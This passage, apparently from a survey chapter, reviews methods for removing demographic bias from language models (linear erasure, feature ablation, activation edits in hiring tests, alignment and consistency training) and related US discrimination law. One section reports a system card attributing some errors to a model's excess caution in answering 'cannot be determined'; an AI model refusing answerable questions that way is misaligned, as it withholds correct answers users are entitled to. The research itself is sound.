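Models often represent a trait as a direction in the space of their vectors. The vectors for women's biographies, for example, may lie further along some direction, on average, than those for men's. If u is a vector of length 1 that points this way, x · u (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how far a vector x lies along it. Erasure subtracts that part:

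edited x = x - (x · u) u

Suppose the gender direction u is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (5, 0). Then x · u is 3, and subtracting 3u from x leaves (3.2, -2.4), which has no component along u. The same edit removes this component from every other vector, so a later step can't read gender from this direction. But if the first entry also recorded work experience, the edit has reduced that value from 5 to 3.2.

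The standard methods use group labels to find the direction. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier, which adds up weighted entries of the vector, to predict gender. They project out the direction it relies on, train another classifier on what is left, and repeat. They call this iterative nullspace projection (INLP). On word vectors, a linear classifier at first separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 percent. However, a small neural network, which can combine entries in more complicated ways, still recovered gender 85 percent of the time.

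Spectral attribute removal (SAL) avoids the repeated training. It calculates how the vectors' entries vary with the group label and removes the directions that vary with it most. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the attribute if and only if every group has the same average vector. Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible.

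Researchers tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for the online biographies used in the scrubbing experiments. The gap between how often the classifier correctly recognized men's and women's occupations fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. When they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1 percent, but the gap rose to 15.8 points. The edited vectors evidently still contained information that let a classifier treat men and women in the same occupation differently.

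### Why equal averages can leave bias within an occupation

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that helps explain how this can happen. Suppose 80 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. A model gives each nurse a score of 1 and each surgeon 0, so women average 0.8 and men 0.2. One way to equalize the averages is to subtract 0.6 from every woman's score. Female nurses then score 0.4 and male nurses 1, while female surgeons score -0.6 and male surgeons 0. The averages match, but within each occupation, gender can now be determined perfectly from the score. If the scores are noisy, the classifier will most easily confuse female nurses with male surgeons.

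The other way is to discard the score, which also discards the information about occupation. The proof covers linear methods and two-way labels. It shows that when the attribute and the task are associated, erasing the attribute across the whole population must either remove the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute readable within at least one class.

The researchers' alternative equalizes the averages separately within each class, so it would not change the original scores in this example. It needs labels for both the attribute and the task. Their experiments used photographs and chest X-rays, not text, but in all four models they tested on photographs, information about the attribute remained within classes after LEACE. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the same danger in 2020, and for some of their experiments they trained each round's gender classifier on people from a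 single occupation.

### Using self-descriptions instead of group labels

According to He and colleagues, fitting any eraser of the kind they study requires labels for the sensitive attribute. Shao and colleagues try to avoid this requirement with H-SAL, which replaces the labels with users' "About Me" texts from the Stack Exchange forums.

For each answer on a forum, a language model turns the question title and the answer into a vector x, and the writer's self-description into a vector h. The researchers then calculate

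C = average over all answers of x hᵀ

where hᵀ is h written as a row. C is a table with a row for each entry of x and a column for each entry of h. If both sets of vectors average zero, it is their cross-covariance matrix, which shows how features of the answers vary with features of the self-descriptions.

A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits C into pairs of directions, one for answers and one for self-descriptions, and ranks the pairs by how strongly they vary together. If U holds the top k answer directions as its columns, the edit is

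edited x = x - U Uᵀ x

This is the earlier subtraction, applied to k directions at once. The researchers keep the language model fixed and train a simple classifier on the edited vectors to predict whether readers found an answer helpful. They no longer need anyone's self-description once they have U.

When SAL uses group labels, the number of groups limits how many useful directions it can find. Self-descriptions supply many more, so the developer has to decide how many to remove. Shao and colleagues suggest looking for a sharp drop in the ranking of directions or, if there is none, setting a limit on lost accuracy. Neither method requires group labels. But for their main results, they removed 50 directions because that reduced bias most overall, which they could only know by measuring the gaps between groups.

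### Results on Stack Exchange

The benchmark covers four forums on programming (StackOverflow), mathematics, computer use (SuperUser) and English. Shao and colleagues counted an answer as helpful if it scored at least 2, or at least 3 on the English forum, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. No user appears in both the training and the test data.

The researchers measured gaps for five attributes: gender, country, type of display name, reputation on the site and level of activity ("engagement"). The last two are not protected attributes. They inferred gender by matching display names to lists of baby names from England and Wales. When an attribute has two groups, the gap is essentially the difference in how often the classifier correctly recognizes an answer as helpful or unhelpful, and when it has more, the gap is based on the spread of those rates.

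The table gives a selection of results, averaged over BERT and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Attribute and forum | Gap before | Gap with SAL | Gap with H-SAL | Accuracy before | Accuracy with SAL | Accuracy with H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, StackOverflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4% | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0% | 60.9% | 57.1% |
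| Country, SuperUser | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 63.4% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| Display name, English | 9.9 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 63.5% | 62.7% | 61.5% |
| Gender, StackOverflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| Gender, SuperUser | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8% | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 63.6% | 62.2% | 61.7% |

Across the 20 combinations of attribute and forum, H-SAL left a smaller gap than SAL in 13, a larger one in five and the same in two. This is surprising because SAL uses labels and H-SAL does not. Shao and colleagues suggest that a label such as "Canada" is a coarse summary, while a self-description may mention places, employers and other details that the model also picks up from the answers.

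However, H-SAL also removes more directions. When each method removed 50, H-SAL did better in ten combinations and worse in eight. That comparison isn't entirely fair to either method, because a group label identifies fewer than 50 directions and the rest are more or less arbitrary.

H-SAL was less accurate than standard SAL in all 20 combinations. The loss was usually one or two percentage points, which can matter on a task this hard. For country on the mathematics forum, accuracy fell from 61.0 to 57.1 percent, a loss of more than a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. The smaller gap may partly reflect a worse classifier, because random guessing produces no gap. As a control, the researchers removed 50 random directions. This changed the gaps much less, but it also hardly reduced accuracy here, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

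The gender results are too uncertain to support a conclusion. The SuperUser test set has only 188 answers from each gender, and the 95 percent interval for the gap after H-SAL runs from about 4 to 22 points. Results for individual models can also differ from the average. For country on the English forum, the average gap changed little, from 10.1 to 9.4 points, but it fell from 13.0 to 6.3 in BERT and rose from 6.5 to 10.9 in Llama 3.1.

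### When self-descriptions can stand in for labels

H-SAL can work only if the self-descriptions reflect the same part of the attribute that shows up in the answers. For example, if the spelling in people's answers reveals their country and their self-descriptions mention where they live, the two sets of vectors will vary together and the method can find the direction for country. It can't find a direction for age if nothing in the self-descriptions is related to age, even when the answers reveal it.

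Shao and colleagues put a number on how strong the links must be. In simplified form, suppose a feature of the answers has a correlation of a with a feature of the self-descriptions, which in turn has a correlation of b with the attribute. If all the correlations are non-negative, then

correlation between answers and attribute ≥ ab - √((1 - a²)(1 - b²))

If a and b are both 0.9, the correlation is at least 0.62, so the direction that the method removes does carry the attribute. If both are 0.7, the bound is slightly negative and guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only when a² + b² is greater than 1. In the benchmark, classifiers predicted gender from the self-descriptions with 62 to 75 percent accuracy, and 75 percent corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5. The answers and self-descriptions would then need a correlation above 0.87 for any guarantee, so the case for H-SAL rests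 on its measured results.

Self-descriptions can also contain information relevant to the task. One user in the benchmark mentions a degree in linguistics, which is relevant to whether an answer about English is good. Erasing whatever varies with these descriptions removes some evidence of expertise along with evidence of background, which may be why accuracy fell. The problem could be worse in hiring, where applicants describe themselves mainly through their qualifications.

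### Removing a stereotype but keeping recognition

Erasing an attribute completely can also damage useful abilities. A translation model, for example, may need to recognize that a name is a woman's. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether one can remove stereotypes about occupations from a model while leaving it able to recognize names. Some researchers instead steer models toward more awareness of race.

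They worked with Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, and a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a model's vectors as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked the model to assign a race or gender to names, where there was a right answer, and to occupations such as "engineer" or "janitor", where there was not. Their measure of bias for race was

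bias = sum over four races of P(race) × log(P(race) / 0.25)

where P(race) is the share of the time that the model gave an occupation that race. The result is zero if the model uses all four equally often. This measures a stereotyped association and not a decision about anyone.

The researchers used one method to estimate how much each feature raised the probability of the model's answer, and another to find features that were active when a particular group came up. They then set the top 100 features in each layer to zero while the model ran. On the race-and-name task, the first method reduced racial bias about occupations by 34.2 percent, while accuracy at recognizing race from names fell only from 94.9 to 92.9 percent. The same method reduced gender bias by 6.1 percent and slightly improved recognition.

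In a more natural test, the model had to identify whom a pronoun referred to when the pronoun's gender contradicted the stereotype for an occupation. Removing gender features raised accuracy from 69.6 to 79.6 percent.

Other removals made bias worse. When Shan and Mueller removed only the race features that both search methods had found in the name task, racial bias nearly doubled, from 0.910 to 1.784. When they removed features that contributed to answers about education, bias about the education that different jobs require rose by 75.5 percent. Before the removal, the model answered "bachelor's" for teachers three-quarters of the time and "master's" the rest. Afterward it always answered "bachelor's", because without the features it used to tell jobs apart, it defaulted to a common answer. Removing the features found by the second method reduced this bias by 30.7 percent.

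The results also depended on word order. When the prompt asked for the race before the occupation, every removal tested increased racial bias. Even the successful removal increased bias for some occupations, including janitor and carpenter, while reducing it for engineer and sheriff. A developer therefore can't assume that removing features linked to race will make a model fairer, and has to measure the effect on each task.

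### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks applied erasure to a task closer to real use, recommending applicants for interviews. They gave models résumés for information-technology jobs under different names, always with an instruction not to discriminate. The instruction worked well with a simple prompt, and four openly available models showed racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points on average. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. Gaps of up to about 12 points appeared in favor of Black candidates, along with smaller gaps in favor of women.

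The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed racial gaps of roughly 6 to 9 points with Meta's description. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before deciding removed most of the gap, but it came back when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 percent of candidates. The bias remained after the researchers deleted all language about diversity from the company's description.

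To remove it, they used an artificial dataset of short scenarios in which the race and gender of the people were known. For each layer, they subtracted the average vector for one group from the average for the other, scaled the result and shortened it to length 1, which gave a direction u. While the model read a résumé, they changed every vector v to

edited v = v - (v · u - m) u

where m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If one group averages 4 and the other 2, every vector ends up at 3. Setting the value to zero instead had badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, some of which could no longer give valid answers.

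The table shows the share of candidates recommended for interview when the prompt included Meta's description, averaged over four versions of the anti-bias instruction.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
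| Gemma 2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

All four gaps nearly vanished, but in different ways. In Mistral, the recommendation rate for Black candidates fell to match the rate for White candidates. In Gemma 3 12B, both rates rose, and the share of all candidates recommended went from 53.5 percent to 67 percent. There is no obvious reason for such a large increase if the edit removed only the influence of race. Gemma's score on a general-knowledge exam also fell by 3.7 points, while Mistral's fell by 0.1.

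The correction worked slightly less well than it appears from the averages. With one of the four instructions, Mistral went from favoring Black candidates by 14.4 points to favoring White candidates by 3.2 points.

The most encouraging result is that the same edit also worked on anonymized résumés that mentioned a historically Black or a mostly White college, even though the researchers used no information about colleges to find the directions. In Mistral, the average gap fell from 7.6 points to about 1. Because the edit acts on the model's representation of race, it can reduce the effect of a proxy that nobody identified in advance. But these tests changed only one detail of a résumé, so they don't show whether the edit would narrow a group gap among real applicants.

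### What blindness at run time requires beforehand

An erased model needs no group label to read a new résumé, and it has less information about the applicant's group to act on. But the eraser itself was built with group information. INLP, SAL and LEACE are group-aware because they need a group label for each example. Shan and Mueller named the groups in their prompts and used names with a known race and gender, and Karvonen and Marks compared artificial examples from each group, so their edits are group-aware too. H-SAL comes closest to avoiding group information, but it is label-free, not strictly blind.

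A strictly blind erasure method, like any blind learner, would have no information about which distinction is protected. In the Stack Exchange experiment, removing random directions did little to reduce the gaps, as one would expect if the choice of direction matters.

Karvonen and Marks needed no information about any real applicant's race or gender, so an employer that can't collect such data could still use their method. However, the method requires access to the model's internal vectors, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

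Most of these experiments also involve little or no training. Karvonen and Marks, like Shan and Mueller, edit a model's vectors only while it runs, so its weights stay the same and the bias returns without the edit. With INLP, SAL, LEACE and H-SAL, researchers typically train a small classifier on the edited vectors and leave the language model that produced them unchanged.

Belrose and colleagues suggest building erasure into pretraining or fine-tuning, so that a model would learn with it in place from the start. They had not tried this, and they warn that the model might learn to encode the protected attribute in a nonlinear form that linear erasure can't remove.

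## Experiments on general alignment training

Most post-training doesn't target any group's error rates or chances of selection. Developers train a model to give helpful answers and avoid harmful ones. This process, often called alignment, might also make the model fairer. If so, a company could reduce bias without collecting group labels. In experiments, alignment has often made models reject stereotypes when asked about them directly, but it has reduced bias less reliably in tasks that don't mention it.

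Alignment training usually doesn't use demographic labels, such as the race of the person in each example. It still isn't strictly identity-blind, because a rater who marks down a racist answer is using information about groups.

### Stereotypes that appear only in indirect tests

Psychologists often measure people's associations indirectly, by timing how quickly they sort words into paired categories, because people who report no prejudice may still associate a group with something bad. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted this idea. They gave a model a man's name, a woman's name and a shuffled list of words about careers and families, and told it to write one of the names beside each word. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*,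 later used the same test and scored it as

score = share of career words given the man's name + share of family words given the woman's name - 1

A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and -1 means every pairing contradicts it. If the man's name gets three of seven career words and the woman's gets five of seven family words, the score is 0.14.

Bai and colleagues tested models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Models that looked almost unbiased on existing benchmarks showed significant bias on 15 of them. The models could often recognize the problem if prompted. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own associations when asked to reconsider. But the experiment with Chilean surnames showed that a biased association doesn't necessarily lead to a biased decision.

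### What alignment changed in Llama 3

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined how alignment affects such associations by comparing the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which differ only in post-training.

The study used 9,232 prompts, with the explicit and implicit ones matched in length, wording and format. An explicit prompt asked how strongly the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". An implicit prompt asked the model to pair the words itself. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant words, or words about guilt and innocence.

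On explicit prompts, 49.6 percent of the base model's answers were biased against Black people, compared with 8.1 percent of the aligned model's. On implicit prompts, the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative words rose from 64.1 percent in the base model to 91.4 percent in the aligned model. Random pairing would give 50 percent.

Alignment may have revealed an existing association instead of strengthening it. Base models are poor at following instructions, and 49.6 percent is about what random answers to the explicit prompts would produce. If some of the base model's pairings were also random, its 64.1 percent would understate the underlying association. The aligned model might then score higher only because it does the task more consistently.

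### Race or color

Sun and colleagues instead think the aligned model treats "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts as colors, so it doesn't use whatever it has learned about avoiding racist answers.

They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. They asked the model whether a masked word referred to race or color. Then they replaced the vector for the masked word with the vector for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt, and calculated

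race-blind score = average rise in P(color) - average rise in P(race)

where the average is over the model's layers. A positive score means that the vector pushed the model toward the color reading. In the aligned model the score was 0.188, almost the same as the 0.189 for prompts that were explicitly about color. For names such as DeShawn and Jake it was -0.345, so the model could represent race when the context was clear. In the base model, the score for "black" and "white" was -0.022, which means that it leaned only slightly toward race.

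The researchers then tried to make the aligned 8B model more aware of race, the reverse of linear erasure. They took the vectors for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model read the implicit prompts. Biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Inserting the vectors worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

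Fine-tuning worked better. After training on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms, the model made biased pairings 42.4 percent of the time. Explicit bias also fell, from 61.1 percent to between 0.5 and 15.1 percent, depending on which layers the researchers trained. The model failed to give a clear answer in 0.7 percent of cases before fine-tuning, but in 16.8 percent after the researchers trained all the layers and 3.7 percent after they trained only the early ones.

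The insertion experiment is good evidence that how the model interprets these words affects the pairings. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret, because the examples also taught the model about discrimination. One answer described how workplace policies affect Black and White employees differently because of "corporate bias". The model may have learned to talk about unfairness as well as recognize race.

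The 8B model is also an imperfect stand-in for the 70B one. Its rate of explicit bias was 61.1 percent, so alignment had not made it look unbiased. The sharp contrast between explicit and implicit bias therefore comes from the 70B model, while the evidence about its cause comes from the 8B model.

The biggest problem is that words such as "black" can refer to color as well as race. When Sun and colleagues used racially distinctive names in the implicit task, the aligned 70B model scored 38.5 percent, below the 50 percent expected of an unbiased model. The model may have been biased against White names, as several résumé audits found, or some of its answers may have paired neither name with the negative words. Either way, the strong association between "black" and negative words did not carry over to Black names.

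When the prompt stated that the words were colors, the figure was 93.6 percent, close to the original 91.4. Colors have associations of their own, so a model that pairs the color black with guilt might not treat Black people worse. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is sensible for text that might offend readers, but an employer can't use it to predict whom the model would interview. Résumés reveal race through names, colleges and affiliations much more often than through an ambiguous use of "black".

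The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that training a model to avoid racist answers may not work on inputs the model doesn't connect with race. Hofmann and colleagues' dialect study is consistent with this, since human feedback improved what models said about African Americans but did not measurably reduce the models' prejudice against the dialect. The experiment doesn't establish that alignment increases racial bias in general.

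### Training a model to be helpful

Alignment combines several kinds of training, and helpfulness training can create differences between groups by itself. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model pretrained on ordinary text. They used 10,000 prompts from conversations that never referred to a person. This is close to strictly blind post-training, although someone had to filter out the conversations about people.

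The resulting model responded similarly to prompts that differed only in race or gender, which is some evidence for blind training. But it was unhelpful, and a model that gives everyone poor answers has less opportunity to favor one group.

Demir and colleagues then trained it to be more helpful. For each prompt the model wrote 16 answers, and a reward model scored them. The training favored answers with a positive value of

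(score - average score for that prompt) / standard deviation of the scores

Over 1,000 training steps, the answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew. On DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, race and gender came to have a larger effect on the odds of a "yes". Three language models also rated the free-form answers as less consistent across groups in substance, tone and assumptions about ability. Agreement between the three models was only fair after correction for chance, so individual ratings are unreliable, though averages over many prompts are more reliable.

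The reward model was part of the cause. It scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white person instead of a black one in 69 percent of comparisons, and when it described a man instead of a woman in 74 percent. Training removes a constant preference like this by subtracting the average score for each prompt. But the reward model also gave answers a bonus when it scored them with the prompt they were originally written for, averaging about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Subtracting the average doesn't remove this bonus, so the language model learns to tailor its answers to each group.

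The result doesn't show that strictly blind reward training would have the same effect. In these runs, every prompt in the helpfulness stage named a race or gender, which gave the model something to tailor its answers to. A better test of blindness would reward helpfulness only on prompts that don't mention people.

### Training a model to be consistent

Consistency training rewards a model for responding the same way to two versions of a prompt. Earlier researchers trained models to answer a prompt containing a biasing detail the same way as a clean version without that detail. Demir and colleagues point out that this requires a clean version to exist and the model to behave well on it. They instead compared prompts for two groups, so their methods are group-aware.

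The simplest method penalizes differences in the model's next-word predictions. It did well on tests with fixed answers but poorly on free-form ones. When asked about the role of a male change management executive, a model trained this way mostly described an ordinary management job. For a female executive, it listed gender expertise and promoting inclusion among her duties.

The best method compares the quality of the answers instead of their wording. Under the prompt about a woman, it scores the answers written for her alongside the answers written for a man, after swapping the gendered words. It then does the same under the prompt about a man:

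penalty = ½ × (average score of her answers - average score of his, reworded)² + ½ × (average score of his answers - average score of hers, reworded)²

Because each comparison uses a single prompt, any constant preference for one group's prompt cancels out. The judges rated this method highest, and it kept most of the gain in helpfulness. But all the consistency methods slowed the growth of bias without stopping it. In a more realistic run that also included prompts where identity was relevant or absent, the DiscrimEval gap ended as large as it did after ordinary helpfulness training.

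Paired prompts are also hard to match exactly. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 9,450 prompts that varied race, gender and age. After removing the racial terms, it found that the wording still differed within 1,729 of the 1,890 groups of prompts that should have been identical. A model could respond to those differences and appear to be responding to race.

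### Reasoning and written principles

A model that writes out its reasoning could detect a stereotype before answering. Apsel and Jones ran the word association test with and without reasoning on the 15 stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found bias. The table shows average scores, where 0 means no bias.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without, o3 with | 0.413 | 0.130 |
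| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The changes for Gemini and Llama could be due to chance. The Claude result is the most convincing because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 differ in more than reasoning. Llama had no built-in reasoning mode, so the researchers only told it to think step by step.

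Reasoning had the largest effect on the stereotype linking Black people with guilt, and almost none on stereotypes about skin tone and weight. This fits Sun and colleagues' idea that a model corrects a stereotype only when it recognizes it, since words like "dark" and "thin" have many ordinary uses.

Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in themselves but tend to appear near bad or good things. Reasoning did not reduce those associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. Instead, the models that improved were probably applying what they had learned about social stereotypes in alignment training. If so, they became fairer by paying attention to demographic groups.

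The benefit may not extend to every task. Apsel and Jones cite studies in which reasoning increased bias on explicit measures. In Karvonen and Marks' hiring tests, the improvement did not persist once the employer became very selective.

Some developers also train models on written principles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company teaches its models the Model Spec, its document on how they should behave, by having them work through many examples of how the principles apply. Such training changes many behaviors at once, so a low bias score in the finished model wouldn't show how much the principles contributed.

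### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Treating everyone identically can also produce mistakes. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups the same.

They built eight new benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Half the questions in each benchmark call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them alike. Four benchmarks test facts, such as whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. The other four test value judgments, such as whether someone should try to increase the number of Black management analysts. The scores are

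difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups on 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, but also favors one group on 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness.

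Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually reduced difference awareness, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation could answer after this instruction that neither sex was overrepresented.

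The factual errors are clear failures, but a low score on the value judgments may only reflect disagreement. Someone who opposes affirmative action would answer that no group needs a special effort, and the benchmark would count this as an error. Wang and colleagues accept that people may contest these values and recommend choosing benchmarks that suit a given use instead of averaging them all.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models often have the necessary knowledge but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four benchmarks on value judgments. Their prompt had the model decide whether the situation justified a distinction before answering the question. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Giving the models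 only definitions of the two principles did worse than the two-step prompt in nearly every combination.

The higher scores don't by themselves prove better judgment, because a model can raise its difference awareness by distinguishing between groups more often, including when it shouldn't. Zhang and colleagues also found that giving a model the correct answer to the first step did not always improve its final decision, and sometimes made it worse.

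An employer may want a hiring model to have a strong tendency to treat groups equally, but that tendency is a defect in a model that answers questions about law or medicine, where a group difference can be part of the correct answer.

### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic measures demographic bias with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). In one question, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organize a book club, and the model must determine who was forgetful. In the ambiguous version the text doesn't reveal this, so the right answer is "unknown". In the other version the text explains that the 22-year-old couldn't remember some members' names. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives these results, with positive bias scores indicating errors that favor stereotypes:

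| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | 0.03% | -0.91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% | 0.02% | -2.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% | 0.55% | 1.77% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 0.10% | -1.84% |

These are strong results for general post-training, since the models almost never answer with a stereotype when the text doesn't contain the answer. They are less accurate when it does. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5.1's small negative score to a slightly greater tendency to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype, so some of the errors seem to come from too much caution.

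A good BBQ score doesn't rule out bias elsewhere. In Demir and colleagues' experiment, a model given ordinary helpfulness training looked unbiased on BBQ while its free-form answers became less consistent across groups.

In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI lists a different test, the First-Person Fairness Evaluation. According to Demir and colleagues, the research behind it used a language model to compare responses and look for harmful stereotypes. This method covers the free-form answers that BBQ leaves out, but it applies the same standard to every task, even to tasks that justify a difference between groups. Neither test has a model choose among job applicants.

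## Which training methods would count as neutral

Strictly blind training has the best claim to be neutral under US law, because nobody uses group information at any stage. But a company that uses a blind model may still be liable if the model produces a disparity the company can't justify. More reliable ways of reducing bias usually need some group information, and using it creates a separate legal risk.

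Three tests cover most of that risk. A method fails the classification test if the model or its training classifies people by group, and it fails the purpose test if the developer chose it to change how groups fare. Failing either one points to disparate treatment. A method fails the effects test if an unjustified disparity remains, which points to disparate impact. No court appears to have ruled on most of the methods described so far, so applying these tests to them means reasoning from cases about exams, school places and voting maps.

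### How a hiring model ends up in court

*Mobley v. Workday* shows why blindness isn't a complete defense. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. He alleges that he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have signaled his race (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

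Workday has publicly defended its tools partly by saying they are blind. The company told Fortune (2025) that they look only at qualifications, and that it doesn't train them to use or even identify protected characteristics. Mobley's complaint, as quoted in O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?*, had already alleged that algorithms can learn "omitted demographic features" by combining details such as zip code, college and memberships.

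Law and the Workplace (2024) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in July 2024 because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. She let the disparate-impact claims continue because the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation of biased training data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. The surviving claims don't depend on whether Workday's tools receive anyone's race.

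Workday also argued that the law doesn't cover it because it only sells software. Lin disagreed, holding that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if employers have handed it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. At the hearing she had asked about a vendor that sells employers a tool that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. If vendors couldn't be liable as agents, she wrote, it seems nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination in that case. Companies that build hiring models therefore have their own reason to worry about bias. In June 2026 Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

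None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates, since at this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true. The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent a class of applicants, and Workday opposed the request in November. It also asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined an age-discrimination claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. It says each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It adds that the plaintiffs' own declarations describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

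Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't record it. Missing group labels can keep applicants from proving a gap and developers from finding one. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### Why algorithms may suit disparate-impact claims

In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler (2026) argue that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than it suits human decision-makers, though many legal scholars think existing civil rights law can't keep up with algorithms. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the plaintiffs couldn't identify a particular practice that caused the disparity, because thousands of managers had each made decisions in their own way. A screening model, by contrast, applies the same criteria to everyone. Judge Lin called Workday's system a "unified policy" in 2025 when she provisionally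 allowed the age-discrimination claims to proceed as a group.

Models are also easier to test. An expert can run one on a set of applicants, compare the results by race, then retrain it without a suspect feature and measure the difference, which nobody can do with a hiring manager. The expert doesn't need to understand how the model works, because the claim depends on its outputs. If the company can't explain the model either, it will have a harder time proving that the practice is a business necessity.

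Kim and Eisler acknowledge that no wave of successful lawsuits has followed. They say this is because applicants often don't know that software screened them and can't see how other applicants fared. They propose letting testers submit fictitious applications, making employers report outcomes by group, and giving regulators the right to audit aggregate results.

Their argument works best for a single model that every employer uses in the same way. But with language models, the order of the résumés or a description of the employer can create a gap or change its size. The "practice" may then be a combination of model, prompt and cutoff that only one employer uses, which is close to what Workday is now arguing.

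### Whether removing bias is itself discrimination

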